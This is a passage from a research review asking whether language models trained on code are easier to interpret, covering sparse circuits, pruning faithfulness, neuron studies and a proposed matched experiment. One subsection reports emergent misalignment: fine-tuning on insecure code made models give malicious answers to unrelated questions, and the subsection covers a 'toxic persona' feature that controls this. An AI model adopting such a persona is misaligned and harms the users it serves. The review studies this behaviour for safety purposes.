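With these numbers, a nested list with two opening brackets would go wrong from the 14th token on.

Gao and colleagues found both kinds of error in the full, unpruned model. A stray bracket in a code comment made it close a flat list with `]]`, and long nested lists made it write `]`. The second error closely tracked the strength of the averaged signal. These errors are better evidence for the circuit than its small size, because the researchers derived them from the mechanism before observing them.

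Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. They may compute an average too, but the shared failure doesn't prove it, since other methods could also become less accurate as lists get longer.

Larger dense models seem to use a less tidy mechanism. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied errors in balancing parentheses in models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They found many attention heads and neurons that each promote an answer independently. Some are reliable across a wide range of inputs, but the model makes mistakes when the unreliable ones dominate. Strengthening the reliable ones raised some models' accuracy from 0% to around 100% without harming their general coding ability. In such a model, a correct explanation of one bracket mechanism could still lead to a wrong prediction of the output, because another mechanism may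 outweigh the one explained.

Even the sparse model's circuit is larger than the three steps suggest. The six channels in this account have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers left out components with another 1,217 edges, and in places they removed redundant nodes by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task.

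### Remembering what a variable holds

The third task depends on an assignment earlier in the program. A later `current` should be followed by `.add` if the program began with `current = set()`, and by `+=` if it began with `current = ""`.

Gao and colleagues believe the model solves this in two steps. First, an attention head copies the name `current` to the position of `set()` or `""`, which in effect labels the value with the variable's name. When `current` appears again, a second head searches for a position with that label and copies the value's type from it.

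They call this explanation partial. The components involved have 100 edges to the rest of the network. Every example in this version of the task also used the variable name `current`, so the circuit may not be a general procedure for looking up variables. Testing this would require programs with many different variable names and distracting assignments.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, built such a test. They trained a dense transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 artificial programs. Each has 16 assignments and a final line that asks for the value of one variable. A shortened example looks like this:

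```
b = 8
k = 3
q = b
m = k
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8, and finding it takes three steps, from `z` to `q` to `b` to the number. The lines about `k` and `m` are distractors. In the real programs, chains have one to four steps.

The model learned the task in three stages. In the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% because it learned to give the number in the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut often worked because long chains tend to start near the top. After about 14,000 steps, accuracy began to rise again and eventually passed 99.9%. Five more training runs with different random starting points went through the same stages.

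Wu and colleagues used interchange interventions to find out how the final model follows a chain. In the example, they would run a second program whose first line is `b = 5` and save the model's activations. They would then run the original program, replacing the activations at one position and layer with the saved ones. If the model now answers 5, that location carries the value that determines the answer.

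The locations where the interventions succeeded trace a path through the program. Over layers 6 to 9, the value moves from the right-hand side of one assignment in the chain to the right-hand side of the next, and heads in the last layers bring it to the output. One attention head takes part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the model reuses an operation. The path is incomplete, however, because in chains of four steps the interventions could not follow the value past the second assignment.

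The researchers also used a linear classifier to find separate groups of dimensions for numbers and for variable names. When they swapped only those dimensions between programs, the swap had the intended effect in 92% of cases for numbers and 87% for names. Most of the probing studies described earlier lack this kind of causal check.

An ordinary probe would have missed much of this. Wu and colleagues trained linear probes to read every variable's value at the end of each line, and accuracy at the best layer was 31%. The model apparently retrieves the values it needs to answer the question rather than keeping a full table of variables. A weak probe result is therefore poor evidence that a model can't track variables.

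When the answer is in the first line, the model still uses its shortcut, sending that number almost directly to the output. It uses the longer procedure mainly for other programs. The two methods perform differently on unfamiliar inputs. When the answer was further down, the model could follow chains of up to 13 steps, though it had trained on at most four. When the answer was in the first line, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. Someone who had traced only the longer procedure would not have expected these failures.

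A model trained on real code could likewise contain more than one of the methods for predicting `return s` in the earlier function `total`, and switch between them.

### Whether a pruned circuit describes the full model

Pruning searches a very large number of subsets for one that gives the right answers, so it could find a subset that does the task in a way the full model never does. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) looked for such cases by repeating the experiment on simple children's stories.

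He trained small two-layer models and tested them on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and deciding whether a sentence ends with a question mark. The main result mostly held up. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on the two pronoun tasks, but only two did on the question task, and by a smaller margin.

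Drori then gave the pruning method a nonsense task, in which the model should write "is" after a sentence about a boy and "when" after one about a girl. Nothing in the stories would teach a model that rule, yet pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task took only about 10 nodes, so the method distinguishes between the two, but researchers would normally accept a 30-node circuit as a real finding. The nonsense task serves the same purpose as the random labels that researchers use to check probes.

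Some nodes also changed function. One was negative for female names in the pruned circuit but positive for male names in the full model. In another circuit, an attention head that normally attends to the name attended equally to every word. The circuit worked only because the remaining value channels were close to zero everywhere except at the name.

The clearest failure came from sentences with two names, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. Every sentence used for pruning had one male and one female name, so choosing the gender opposite to the second name worked equally well. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it mostly used the correct rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random settings and kept the 77 circuits that did well on the original sentences. Many used the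 wrong rule and gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender.

One cause may be the network's last normalisation step, which rescales the activations to a standard size. Suppose the signal for the right answer has strength 1 in a full model whose activations have an overall size of 10. If pruning shrinks that size to 2, rescaling makes the same signal five times stronger than in the full model. Drori prevented this by fixing the scale at its value in the full model, and the circuits became much larger. Fixing the scale improved the answers on same-gender sentences for one of the two models he tested but made them worse for the other.

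In an important departure from the original experiments, Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues fixed them at their averages. He chose zero because it usually gave him smaller circuits. He later wrote that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. One reply to his post reported that setting nodes to zero generally gave larger circuits, so the effect may depend on the model or the task.

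Another reply suggested that removing many nodes at once can mislead because some of them may have large effects that happen to cancel out, and pruning can choose a combination that leaves exactly the desired answer. The proposed remedy is to let an opponent restore whichever removed nodes do the most damage. If the circuit explains the behaviour, restoring them shouldn't matter. However, the opponent needs limits, or it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise.

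Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, not that sparse training fails to make models clearer. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged part of the problem. Their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which one should be able to replace an irrelevant node with any value it takes on ordinary text, not just its average. In early attempts, this condition proved much harder to meet than that of mean ablation.

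Of the three examples, the bracket circuit holds up best against the criticism, because the researchers used it to predict correctly how the unpruned model would behave on new inputs. They also checked their descriptions of the nodes in all three circuits by editing activations. But their account of how the model tracks a variable's type still relies mainly on inspecting the pruned circuit, so the criticism applies more strongly to it.

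### Explaining single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied when a single weight matters across all of a model's text, rather than on a chosen task. They set the weight to zero and collected the places where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 short Python conditions to describe those places, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`".

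To score a condition $f$, they switched the weight back on only where $f$ holds:

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\varnothing} - L_0}$$

Here $L_0$ is the intact model's prediction error, $L_{\varnothing}$ is the error with the weight removed everywhere, and $L_f$ is the error with it restored only where $f$ holds. A recovery of 1 means the weight matters only in those places. The researchers also restored the weight only where $f$ does not hold, which should recover almost nothing. A weight counted as interpretable if restoring it where $f$ holds recovered at least 75%, restoring it elsewhere recovered at most 25%, and $f$ held for no more than half of all tokens. The last rule excludes conditions that pass just by holding nearly everywhere.

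The figures were 100% and 0% for the sparse Python model's weight tied to `import` and `from`. The method can also break down what a neuron does. In that model, a neuron that seemed simply to detect numbers had nine incoming weights with separate conditions, including ones for numbers with one, two or three digits.

The strictest test scored each condition on ten more samples of text and required a reliably high average. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed.

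| Model | Training text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model | Python | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | Stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | Stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters (dense) | General text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The order was the same whichever of four language models wrote the conditions, although the percentages on the less strict tests varied by up to 30 points. Most of the conditions were simple checks for particular tokens, and none tracked anything across a passage, such as whether a string is still open. The conditions also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Someone who knew that a weight matters at every `import` would still need the rest of the circuit to predict what the model imports. By the strictest measure, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model remain unexplained.

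### What sparsity contributes and what code contributes

The 16-fold difference in circuit size is between two models trained on the same Python, so it measures the effect of sparsity. It doesn't bear on any of the four readings of the claim that code models are easier to interpret, and the string circuit doesn't prove that claim.

Sparsity also makes models of ordinary language easier to interpret. On stories, Drori's sparse models mostly had smaller circuits than dense ones, and his sparse model had more than six times the dense model's share of interpretable weights. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports compact, readable circuits in a language model that limits how many neurons are active at once rather than how many weights are nonzero. The model's neurons scored 0.866 on an automated interpretability test, but untrained networks can also do well on such tests.

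The best available hint about code is the difference between the two sparse models in the table, 15.0% for Python and 9.6% for stories. The difference is in the direction the code-only reading predicts, but the models also differ in size, number of layers and degree of sparsity, any of which could explain it. The scoring method may also favour code, since conditions about single tokens suit a language with fixed keywords like `import`.

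Comparing the circuits themselves is no more reliable. The circuit for closing a string had 12 nodes, while Drori, using the same type of ablation, estimated about 100 for matching a pronoun. This gap is weak evidence of a large advantage for code, because Gao and colleagues chose an example that seemed simple and removed leftover nodes by hand.

A proper test of whether training only on code makes a model easier to interpret would require training two sparse models of the same size, one on Python and one on English, with the same number of tokens and equally simple text. Both would then be pruned on tasks of similar difficulty, such as matching a quotation mark and matching a pronoun. None of these studies did this. The effect of simple text would also need to be tested separately, because both the Python and the stories were deliberately plain, and neither team measured how much that helped.

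The variable-binding experiment has a similar limitation. Wu and colleagues used programs that look like Python but contain only letters, digits and assignments. The researchers could control exactly what the right answer depended on, and could easily change one number and follow the consequences. That is an advantage of formal languages for research, but it doesn't imply that a model trained on ordinary repositories has an equally clean mechanism.

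### The limits of cost and scale

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because graphics processors get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that do block multiplication are about 16 times as fast as everything else on the chip combined. Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built hardware couldn't completely close the gap, because the chip would need extra wiring to route every weight individually.

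They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, a problem that Barez and colleagues still described as unsolved in November 2026. Even JetBrains' small first Mellum model has 4 billion parameters. The researchers don't expect to train leading models this way. They hope to build understandable models up to the level of GPT-3, from 2020, and look for the same mechanisms in larger ones. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says the results don't guarantee that the approach will extend to more capable systems.

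One way around this problem is to link a sparse model to an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained such a pair with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at every layer. They then changed the sparse model's representation of the quote type from double to single and carried the change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of writing a single quote rose steeply. The effect was weaker in a second test, when they tried to make the dense model treat `return True` like `while True`, which needs a colon after it. Both tests used a four-layer dense model, and the researchers present them as preliminary.

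Researchers may also be able to extract sparse connections from a model that is already trained. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a dense weight matrix $W$ as the product $AB$ of two matrices whose entries are mostly zero. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that has only a few inputs and outputs, so researchers can switch it off like a node in a sparse model.

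Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small, a general model, and compared the result with a sparse model they had trained from scratch. The two had about the same prediction error (3.44 and 3.45), but the version extracted from GPT-2 needed less than 1% as many training tokens. On two of four tasks, including one about documentation inside Python functions, removing the trained sparse model's circuits did little or no harm, which suggests that the model didn't depend on them. This is only weak evidence against the OpenAI results, because Yan and colleagues' sparse model kept about a third of its weights rather than 1 in 1,000 and had no limit on active neurons.

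The extraction method also worked on Qwen3.5-27B, a general model with 27 billion parameters, but the researchers replaced only one of its matrices. This lets them study one step of a computation in a large model, but it doesn't show the complete path from input to output that makes the string circuit convincing.

Finding circuits may not require sparse weights. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that the ordinary neurons of dense language models give as sparse a description as autoencoder features do, and it traces circuits directly through those neurons. If this holds for large coding models, researchers could study the models people actually use. They would still have to show that a circuit predicts the full model's behaviour on new inputs, as the bracket circuit did.

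## Putting code and ordinary language through the same test

The circuits and probes described so far come mostly from studies of code alone, so they can't show whether code has an advantage over anything else. A few studies apply one method to both code and English, or to both a code model and a general one. None was designed to test whether code models are easier to interpret, and each has an uncontrolled difference that could explain its result.

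### Code Llama beside Llama 3.1

*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Code Llama 7B with the general model Llama 3.1 8B, using three methods that don't require training a probe.

The first is the logit lens, which reads a model's unfinished prediction by applying the final conversion into token probabilities to an earlier layer:

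$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h^{(\ell)}) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h^{(\ell)})\,W_U$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the list of activations after layer $\ell$, and the matrix $W_U$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The researchers had both models translate short programs between seven programming languages. At each layer, they took the ten most probable tokens and looked them up in a list of English words and in the keyword lists of 22 programming languages.

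In both models, the lens showed little in the first half of the layers. From about layer 15, English words and programming keywords became more probable than the correct token, which then overtook them in later layers. English words were the largest group. In one translation from Java to Rust, Code Llama had to write `..`, which marks a range in Rust. At that position, the lens showed "until" and "through", which have a similar meaning but aren't keywords in either language.

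Part of the pattern may come from how the tokens were counted, so it does not establish that the models translate code into English as an intermediate step. An English dictionary is far longer than any list of keywords, and many keywords (`if`, `for`, `return`) are also English words. Apart from the language the model was writing, the programming languages that turned up most often were C++ and C#, which also have some of the longest keyword lists. Many of the correct tokens were variable names or punctuation, which are not on any of the lists.

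The lens showed one difference in the code model's favour. In Code Llama, the correct token's probability rose gradually through the second half of the network, while in Llama 3.1 it stayed low for longer and jumped in the top three layers. An observer could therefore detect Code Llama's answer earlier in the network, though the lens may just work better on one model's layers than on the other's.

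The second method, MEXA, tests whether a model represents the same program similarly in two languages. It condenses each program's activations into one list of numbers and checks whether a program is closer to its own translation than to any other program. The score is the share of programs that pass. On 581 programs, each available in all seven languages, Llama 3.1 scored higher than Code Llama for every pair of languages.

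The third method looks for neurons that serve one language. For each neuron, the researchers measured how often it was active on English and on each of eleven programming languages (they counted HTML as one). They scaled these rates to add up to 1 and computed their entropy:

$$\mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_{z} p'_z \log p'_z$$

where $p'_z$ is the scaled rate for language $z$. A neuron that is active on only one language scores 0, and one that is equally active on all twelve gets the highest possible score. Kargaran and colleagues then switched off the low-scoring neurons for each language and measured how much worse the model predicted all of them.

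In Llama 3.1, switching off the neurons chosen for a language usually harmed performance on that language most. For Java and C#, it harmed performance on other languages nearly as much. Llama 3.1 also represented programs in these two languages most like their translations, so few neurons may be specific to either one. In Code Llama, the method worked clearly only for English. Switching off more than 12,500 neurons sometimes harmed performance on other languages more than on the intended one.

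By this measure, the general model is easier to separate into language-specific parts. Yin and colleagues found the opposite in the experiment described earlier. Qwen2.5-Coder seemed to keep Python and JavaScript more separate than Llama 3.1 8B did. Both teams used the same general model, so the disagreement must come from the different code models or the different ways of choosing neurons. Specialisation in code can't explain both results. Yin and colleagues also found that neurons chosen only because they are active on a language may not matter for processing it, which could explain the weak effects in Code Llama.

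The comparison is an imperfect test of the specialisation reading because Code Llama was not built from Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 is newer, slightly larger and was trained on 15 trillion tokens that included code.

### The same sum in symbols, code and words

Testing the same model on both code and ordinary language removes this problem. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three small Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. This tests the input reading, which is that any model is easier to interpret when it is processing code.

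They looked for the neurons responsible in four steps:

1. For each format and operation, they collected problems that the model solved correctly.
2. They replaced single neurons' activations with those from a different problem and ranked the neurons by the effect on the answer.
3. They kept the neurons that ranked highly in all three formats. To test this shared set, they fixed either the shared neurons or all the other late-layer neurons at their average activation.
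4. They took sums that a model solved in one format but not in another and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one.

In the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the shared neurons alone preserved nearly all of the performance on addition and subtraction, and fixing them at their average activations quickly destroyed it. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer from code or word problems into failed symbolic problems repaired more than 97% of additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons repaired almost none.

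Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures in one format come from a shared circuit in the wrong state, not from a separate circuit. The repairs alone don't establish this. The researchers copied activations at the last position from layer 16 onward, and a linear probe could read the answer there from about layer 19. The copied activations may therefore have already contained the answer, which would repair the failed run's output even if the model used a different circuit to compute the answer in each format.

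There is some evidence that the earlier steps differ. Naganna and colleagues cite a study which found that the attention connections that carry the numbers to the last position in plain sums were not enough for code and word problems.

A second study suggests that the sharing is more limited. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 general models sums in numerals and in words, such as "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". Median accuracy fell from 87.4% with numerals to 36.4% with words. They took the most important 1% of neurons for each format and divided the number in both sets by the number in either. The average was 0.145, so the two formats shared about a quarter of their most important neurons.

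The two results conflict less than they appear to. Naganna and colleagues searched for neurons only in later layers and only on problems the model had solved. De Varda and colleagues found that 12 of 13 models used the numeral circuit more on English sums they answered correctly than on those they got wrong. Testing only solved problems therefore selects the cases in which the formats share the most circuitry.

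For the input reading, the useful figures compare formats within a model. The table combines how often the model multiplied correctly with how well a linear probe could read the answer on problems the model had solved.

| Model | Measurement | Symbols | Python | Word problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Multiplication accuracy | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |
| | Best probe accuracy | 92.4% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
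| Llama 3.2 1B | Multiplication accuracy | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| | Best probe accuracy | 73.3% | 78.4% | 69.5% |

Python has a large advantage in accuracy but a much smaller one in readability. In each model, the answer became readable at the same layer in all three formats. This is some of the cleanest evidence for the input interpretation, but the effect is only a few percentage points and could depend on the wording of the prompts.

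The evidence is weaker for the idea that code has simpler mechanisms of its own. The late steps of arithmetic seem to be largely the same whether the problem is written as Python or as a story. Those steps are also messy, relying on what earlier researchers called a "bag of heuristics", in which some neurons respond to a range of values, others respond to a remainder or a pattern of digits, and their combined output determines the answer. Python's exact definition of addition did not give the model an exact adding procedure that someone could read off.

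### How much two code models differ

A difference between a code model and a general model can't be attributed to training on code without knowing how much two code models differ from each other. Wilam (2026) measured this in *What, Where, and How* for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. For each of 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs, he wrote some prompts that used the construct and others that contained only its keyword, for instance inside a comment. He counted the neurons that were active for the construct but not for the keyword alone.

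Largely the same constructs had many such neurons in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, but the signal was clearest in layers 17 to 19 of Qwen and layers 6 and 7 of DeepSeek for both languages. A researcher who compared the models only at layer 7 would conclude that DeepSeek represents code constructs far more clearly, and would conclude the reverse at layer 18. Comparing a code model with a general model at a single layer could lead to the same mistake.

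In both models, the share of construct-specific neurons was two to three times as large for Rust constructs as for Python constructs. Wilam attributes the difference to Rust's less ambiguous keywords. The results of comparing English with Python may therefore not hold for English and Rust.

### Models trained from scratch on English or code

Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, came closest to a matched test of models trained only on code. He trained 25 small models with the same architecture (GPT-2 small), tokenizer and settings, five on each of five kinds of text: simple English stories, Python, C, assembly (a readable form of the instructions a processor runs) and machine code written out as text. The C, assembly and machine-code texts contained the same functions.

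Parra measured how well each model's activations predicted brain activity in people reading or listening to English, not how interpretable the models were. On one set of recordings, the average correlation was 0.122 for the models trained on English stories, 0.069 for the code models and 0.064 for untrained networks. The English models also did better on a second set, but two others showed no reliable difference between English and code.

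This is useful evidence about brain alignment because it shows that a code model's positive score may owe almost nothing to its training, but it is weak evidence about interpretability. The recordings come from people processing English, and reading code relies mainly on other brain regions, so training on English gives a model an obvious advantage. A network could also resemble the brain closely and still be impossible to explain.

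Two of Parra's other measurements look more relevant. One compares how the five models trained on the same text represented the English sentences from the first set of recordings. Similarity in the later layers averaged 0.90 for the story models, 0.81 for C and 0.71 for Python, compared with 0.67 for untrained networks. If this pattern also held for code inputs, an explanation of one Python model would be less likely to apply to another. But the code models' training data contained hardly any English sentences, so their lower similarity may mean little.

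The other is the effective number of dimensions, which estimates how many directions carry most of the variation in the activations. If the activations vary by amounts $\lambda_i$ along their main directions, it is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The dimension count is 10 when ten directions are equally important and close to 1 when one direction dominates. The machine-code models used about three dimensions for the English sentences, and the story models used up to about 26. The lower count probably means that the machine-code models hardly distinguished one English sentence from another, not that they are easier to interpret.

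The training was not fully matched either. Each model processed about the same number of tokens, but that took nearly seven passes through the Python files, about one through the stories and a third of one through the assembly code. Exact duplicates made up 64% of the Python files. The stories were also deliberately simple, unlike the C functions.

### Training on insecure code changes more than code

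The comparisons so far cover how a model processes a given text, but other experiments test how training on code changes the rest of the model. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates of malicious answers in their study as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the requests presented the same code as material for a security course.

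Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the fine-tuning on four models, with secure code as a control. GPT-4o rated the answers to the eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100 for alignment:

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
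| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The insecure code did more damage than the secure code in every model. In the two Qwen models, even the secure code lowered the score.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations to find out what had changed inside the model. They ranked the features by how much more active they became after harmful fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened the top 1,000 one at a time. They called the feature that most strongly controlled misalignment the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

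Harmful fine-tuning also weakens other features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) describes one that is normally active at the start of every assistant reply. Strengthening it in the misaligned models brought their misalignment scores below 1%.

None of these features is about code. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those that most activated similar features in four open models, which they had fine-tuned on harmful medical, legal and security advice. These documents were often stories about villains and domination. Subject matter alone was not enough to reliably cause misalignment, because fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not do so, while fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same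 material did.

Nadaf found a related structure in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model read the same replies twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, and recorded how the activations differed. The differences were along mostly the same few directions for code as for three unrelated subjects. He also found that the original effect is not universal. After 375 training steps on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational version, the reverse of the original pattern.

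The lesson for the specialisation reading is that fine-tuning on code can change parts of a model unrelated to programming. A researcher who tested only the model's code features before and after fine-tuning could report that it had become easier to interpret while missing the most important change, which compilers and unit tests would not detect either.

The experiments are encouraging for interpretability in general, but not for code in particular. Wang and colleagues trained models on varying proportions of good and bad data. The toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% bad data, for both insecure code and health advice, although the models still gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code, so the feature gave an early warning in both cases. The researchers attribute the weaker effect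 of code to how they generated the data and to the code-trained models often answering with code, which the grader did not count as misaligned.

A model trained only on code might never learn a villain persona. That would be an advantage over general models, but nobody has tested it, and such a model could not hold the conversations in which the misalignment appeared.

Costa and Vicente also give a reason not to equate simple activations with safe or well-understood ones. They had Qwen3 play 1,000 different characters and counted the effective dimensions along which its activations varied, with fewer dimensions meaning simpler activations. The count was lower for the misaligned model, which had been trained on insecure code, than for the original model or the one trained on secure code.

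### A matched experiment

No published study appears to have measured interpretability in models that differ only in whether they learned from code or from English. The earlier sections and the comparisons above make it fairly clear what such a study would need.

#### Models and data

The models could be the size of Parra's, with one tokenizer trained on equal samples of all the texts. Each would see the same number of tokens, with duplicates removed and no text repeated. There would be six training sets:

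- simple Python programs
- simple English stories
- varied Python from real projects
- varied technical English, such as manuals and statutes
- half the varied Python and half the technical English
- all of the varied Python and all of the technical English

The test includes the simple texts because a narrow subject may make a model easier to interpret in any language, as the argument from superposition predicts.

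The last two sets stand in for general models. The model trained on half of each gets less Python than the pure Python model, while the one trained on all of both gets twice as many tokens as the others. If their results are similar, neither difference matters much. The experiment needs 30 models, with five random starting points for each set, plus untrained copies for reference.

#### Tasks and labels

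Code is more predictable than English, so the Python models would make fewer errors overall after the same training. The comparison should therefore use pairs of tasks of equal difficulty.

| What the model has to do | Python version | English version |
|---|---|---|
| Remember an opening mark | Close with `)` or `]` | Close an aside with a bracket or a dash |
| Complete a pair | `in` after `for`, a colon after `while` | "or" after "either", "nor" after "neither" |
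| Look up an earlier fact | `.add` or `+=`, depending on a variable's first value | "he" or "she", depending on who did something earlier |
| Keep track of nesting | `]` or `]]` | A singular or plural verb after a nested clause |

In the code and ordinary-language versions of each task, both answers should be equally common, and the decisive token should be equally far back, with the same number of distractors in between. A simple predictor that sees only the last few tokens should do equally badly on both. The researchers would then compare only models that get at least 95% right, and drop any pair of tasks that one group of models can't learn.

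The labels also have to be equally reliable. Suppose a probe reads a yes-or-no property correctly 95% of the time in both languages. The parser's labels for Python are all correct, but 8% of the labels for English are wrong. The measured score for English is then

$$0.95 \times 0.92 + 0.05 \times 0.08 = 0.878,$$

and code seems to have an advantage of seven points that comes entirely from the labels. Generating the test sentences from templates avoids this, because the right answer is known in advance. For real text, the researchers could flip the same share of the Python labels at random.

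#### What to measure

The main score should be how much an explanation helps someone predict the model. One team traces the circuit for a task and writes down how it works. Someone who has never examined the model then predicts its answers to new inputs, many of them chosen because the model tends to get them wrong. Another person does the same without the explanation, after seeing only example inputs and answers. The gain is

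$$G = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the share of correct predictions. It is the fraction of the remaining errors that the explanation removes.

Dividing by the initial errors matters because a model's behaviour on code may be easy to predict without any explanation. If explanations raise prediction accuracy from 94% to 95% for Python and from 70% to 85% for English, Python has the higher final accuracy. But $G$ is only 0.17 for Python, compared with 0.5 for English, so the English explanation helped the reader much more.

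Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each circuit. At that pace, four tasks for each of the 20 single-language models and eight for each of the ten mixed ones would take 160 working days. Language models could write most of the explanations and people could check a sample, as long as the procedure is the same for every group.

Circuit size and probe scores can serve as secondary measures, with precautions. Because of Wilam's result, the researchers should choose the best layer separately for each model, using data kept out of the final test. They should report several circuit sizes, because what looks localised depends on the budget and the probe, according to the subtitle of *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026). Running the methods on nonsense tasks and untrained networks would show how high the scores can get when there is nothing to find.

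A probe should also come with a test of whether the model can use the information the probe reads. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) copied the activation list from the end of a prompt about a short program into a new prompt that contained only the question. If the remaining layers then gave the right answer, the model could use the information at that point. In Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, this happened on average 10.7 layers after a probe could first read the answer, a gap of about 38% of the network's depth. The average gap ranged from 24% to 42% across 16 models, including general ones, so the code model's gap was not unusual.

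#### Results that would count for or against

The researchers should decide before training how large a difference would matter. A difference of 0.1 in $G$ that holds across most task pairs and random starts seems like a reasonable threshold.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Python-only models have a higher $G$ than English-only models, and a higher $G$ on Python tasks than the mixed models | Supports the code-only reading |
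| Mixed models have a higher $G$ on Python tasks than on English ones, and match the Python-only models | Supports the input reading, but not the code-only reading |
| Models trained on simple text have a higher $G$ in both languages, with no gap between the languages | A narrow subject helps, and code as such does not |
| Python circuits are smaller, but $G$ is the same | Code gives more compact circuits, but people don't understand them better |
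| Every difference is reliably below 0.1 | Counts against both readings at this scale |

A second stage could test the specialisation reading by training one copy of each mixed model further on Python and another on the same amount of mixed text. The copy trained on mixed text is the control that Code Llama lacked. For larger models, the researchers could start with Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder, which come in matching sizes but also lack that control.

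*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a tool that learns one set of features for two models and separates the features they share from those found in only one. In a comparison of a Qwen model with a Llama model, it found a feature for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives only in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism only in Llama. The researchers could apply it to the two copies to list the features that the extra Python had added or removed. They would still have to measure $G$, because the list would not show whether the result was easier to understand.

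Researchers should measure interpretability on English tasks as well as Python ones, and put open-ended questions to both the general model and the copy given extra Python training. If the extra training makes the circuits that handle code easier to understand but changes the model's answers to unrelated questions in ways that no explanation predicts, the specialised model is not easier to interpret overall.

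## Checking the code itself with static analysis, tests and proofs

A reviewer can also examine the program a model wrote without looking inside the model. The checks are the same whether a code model, a general model or a person wrote the program, so they give neither kind of model an advantage. They are relevant if the question is whether an agent is easier to monitor when its work is code, because a reviewer can compile and run code but not, for example, a business letter.

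### Five checks on one function

Suppose a coding agent has to return the highest price below a limit, or 0 if there is none. All prices are positive whole numbers. The agent writes this:

```python
def highest_below(prices: list[int], limit: int) -> int:
    for p in prices:
        if p < limit:
            best = p
    return best
```

The function has two faults, and the two cheapest checks miss both.

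Parsing takes a fraction of a second and shows only that the text is valid Python. The parser would reject a missing colon, but it accepts this function.

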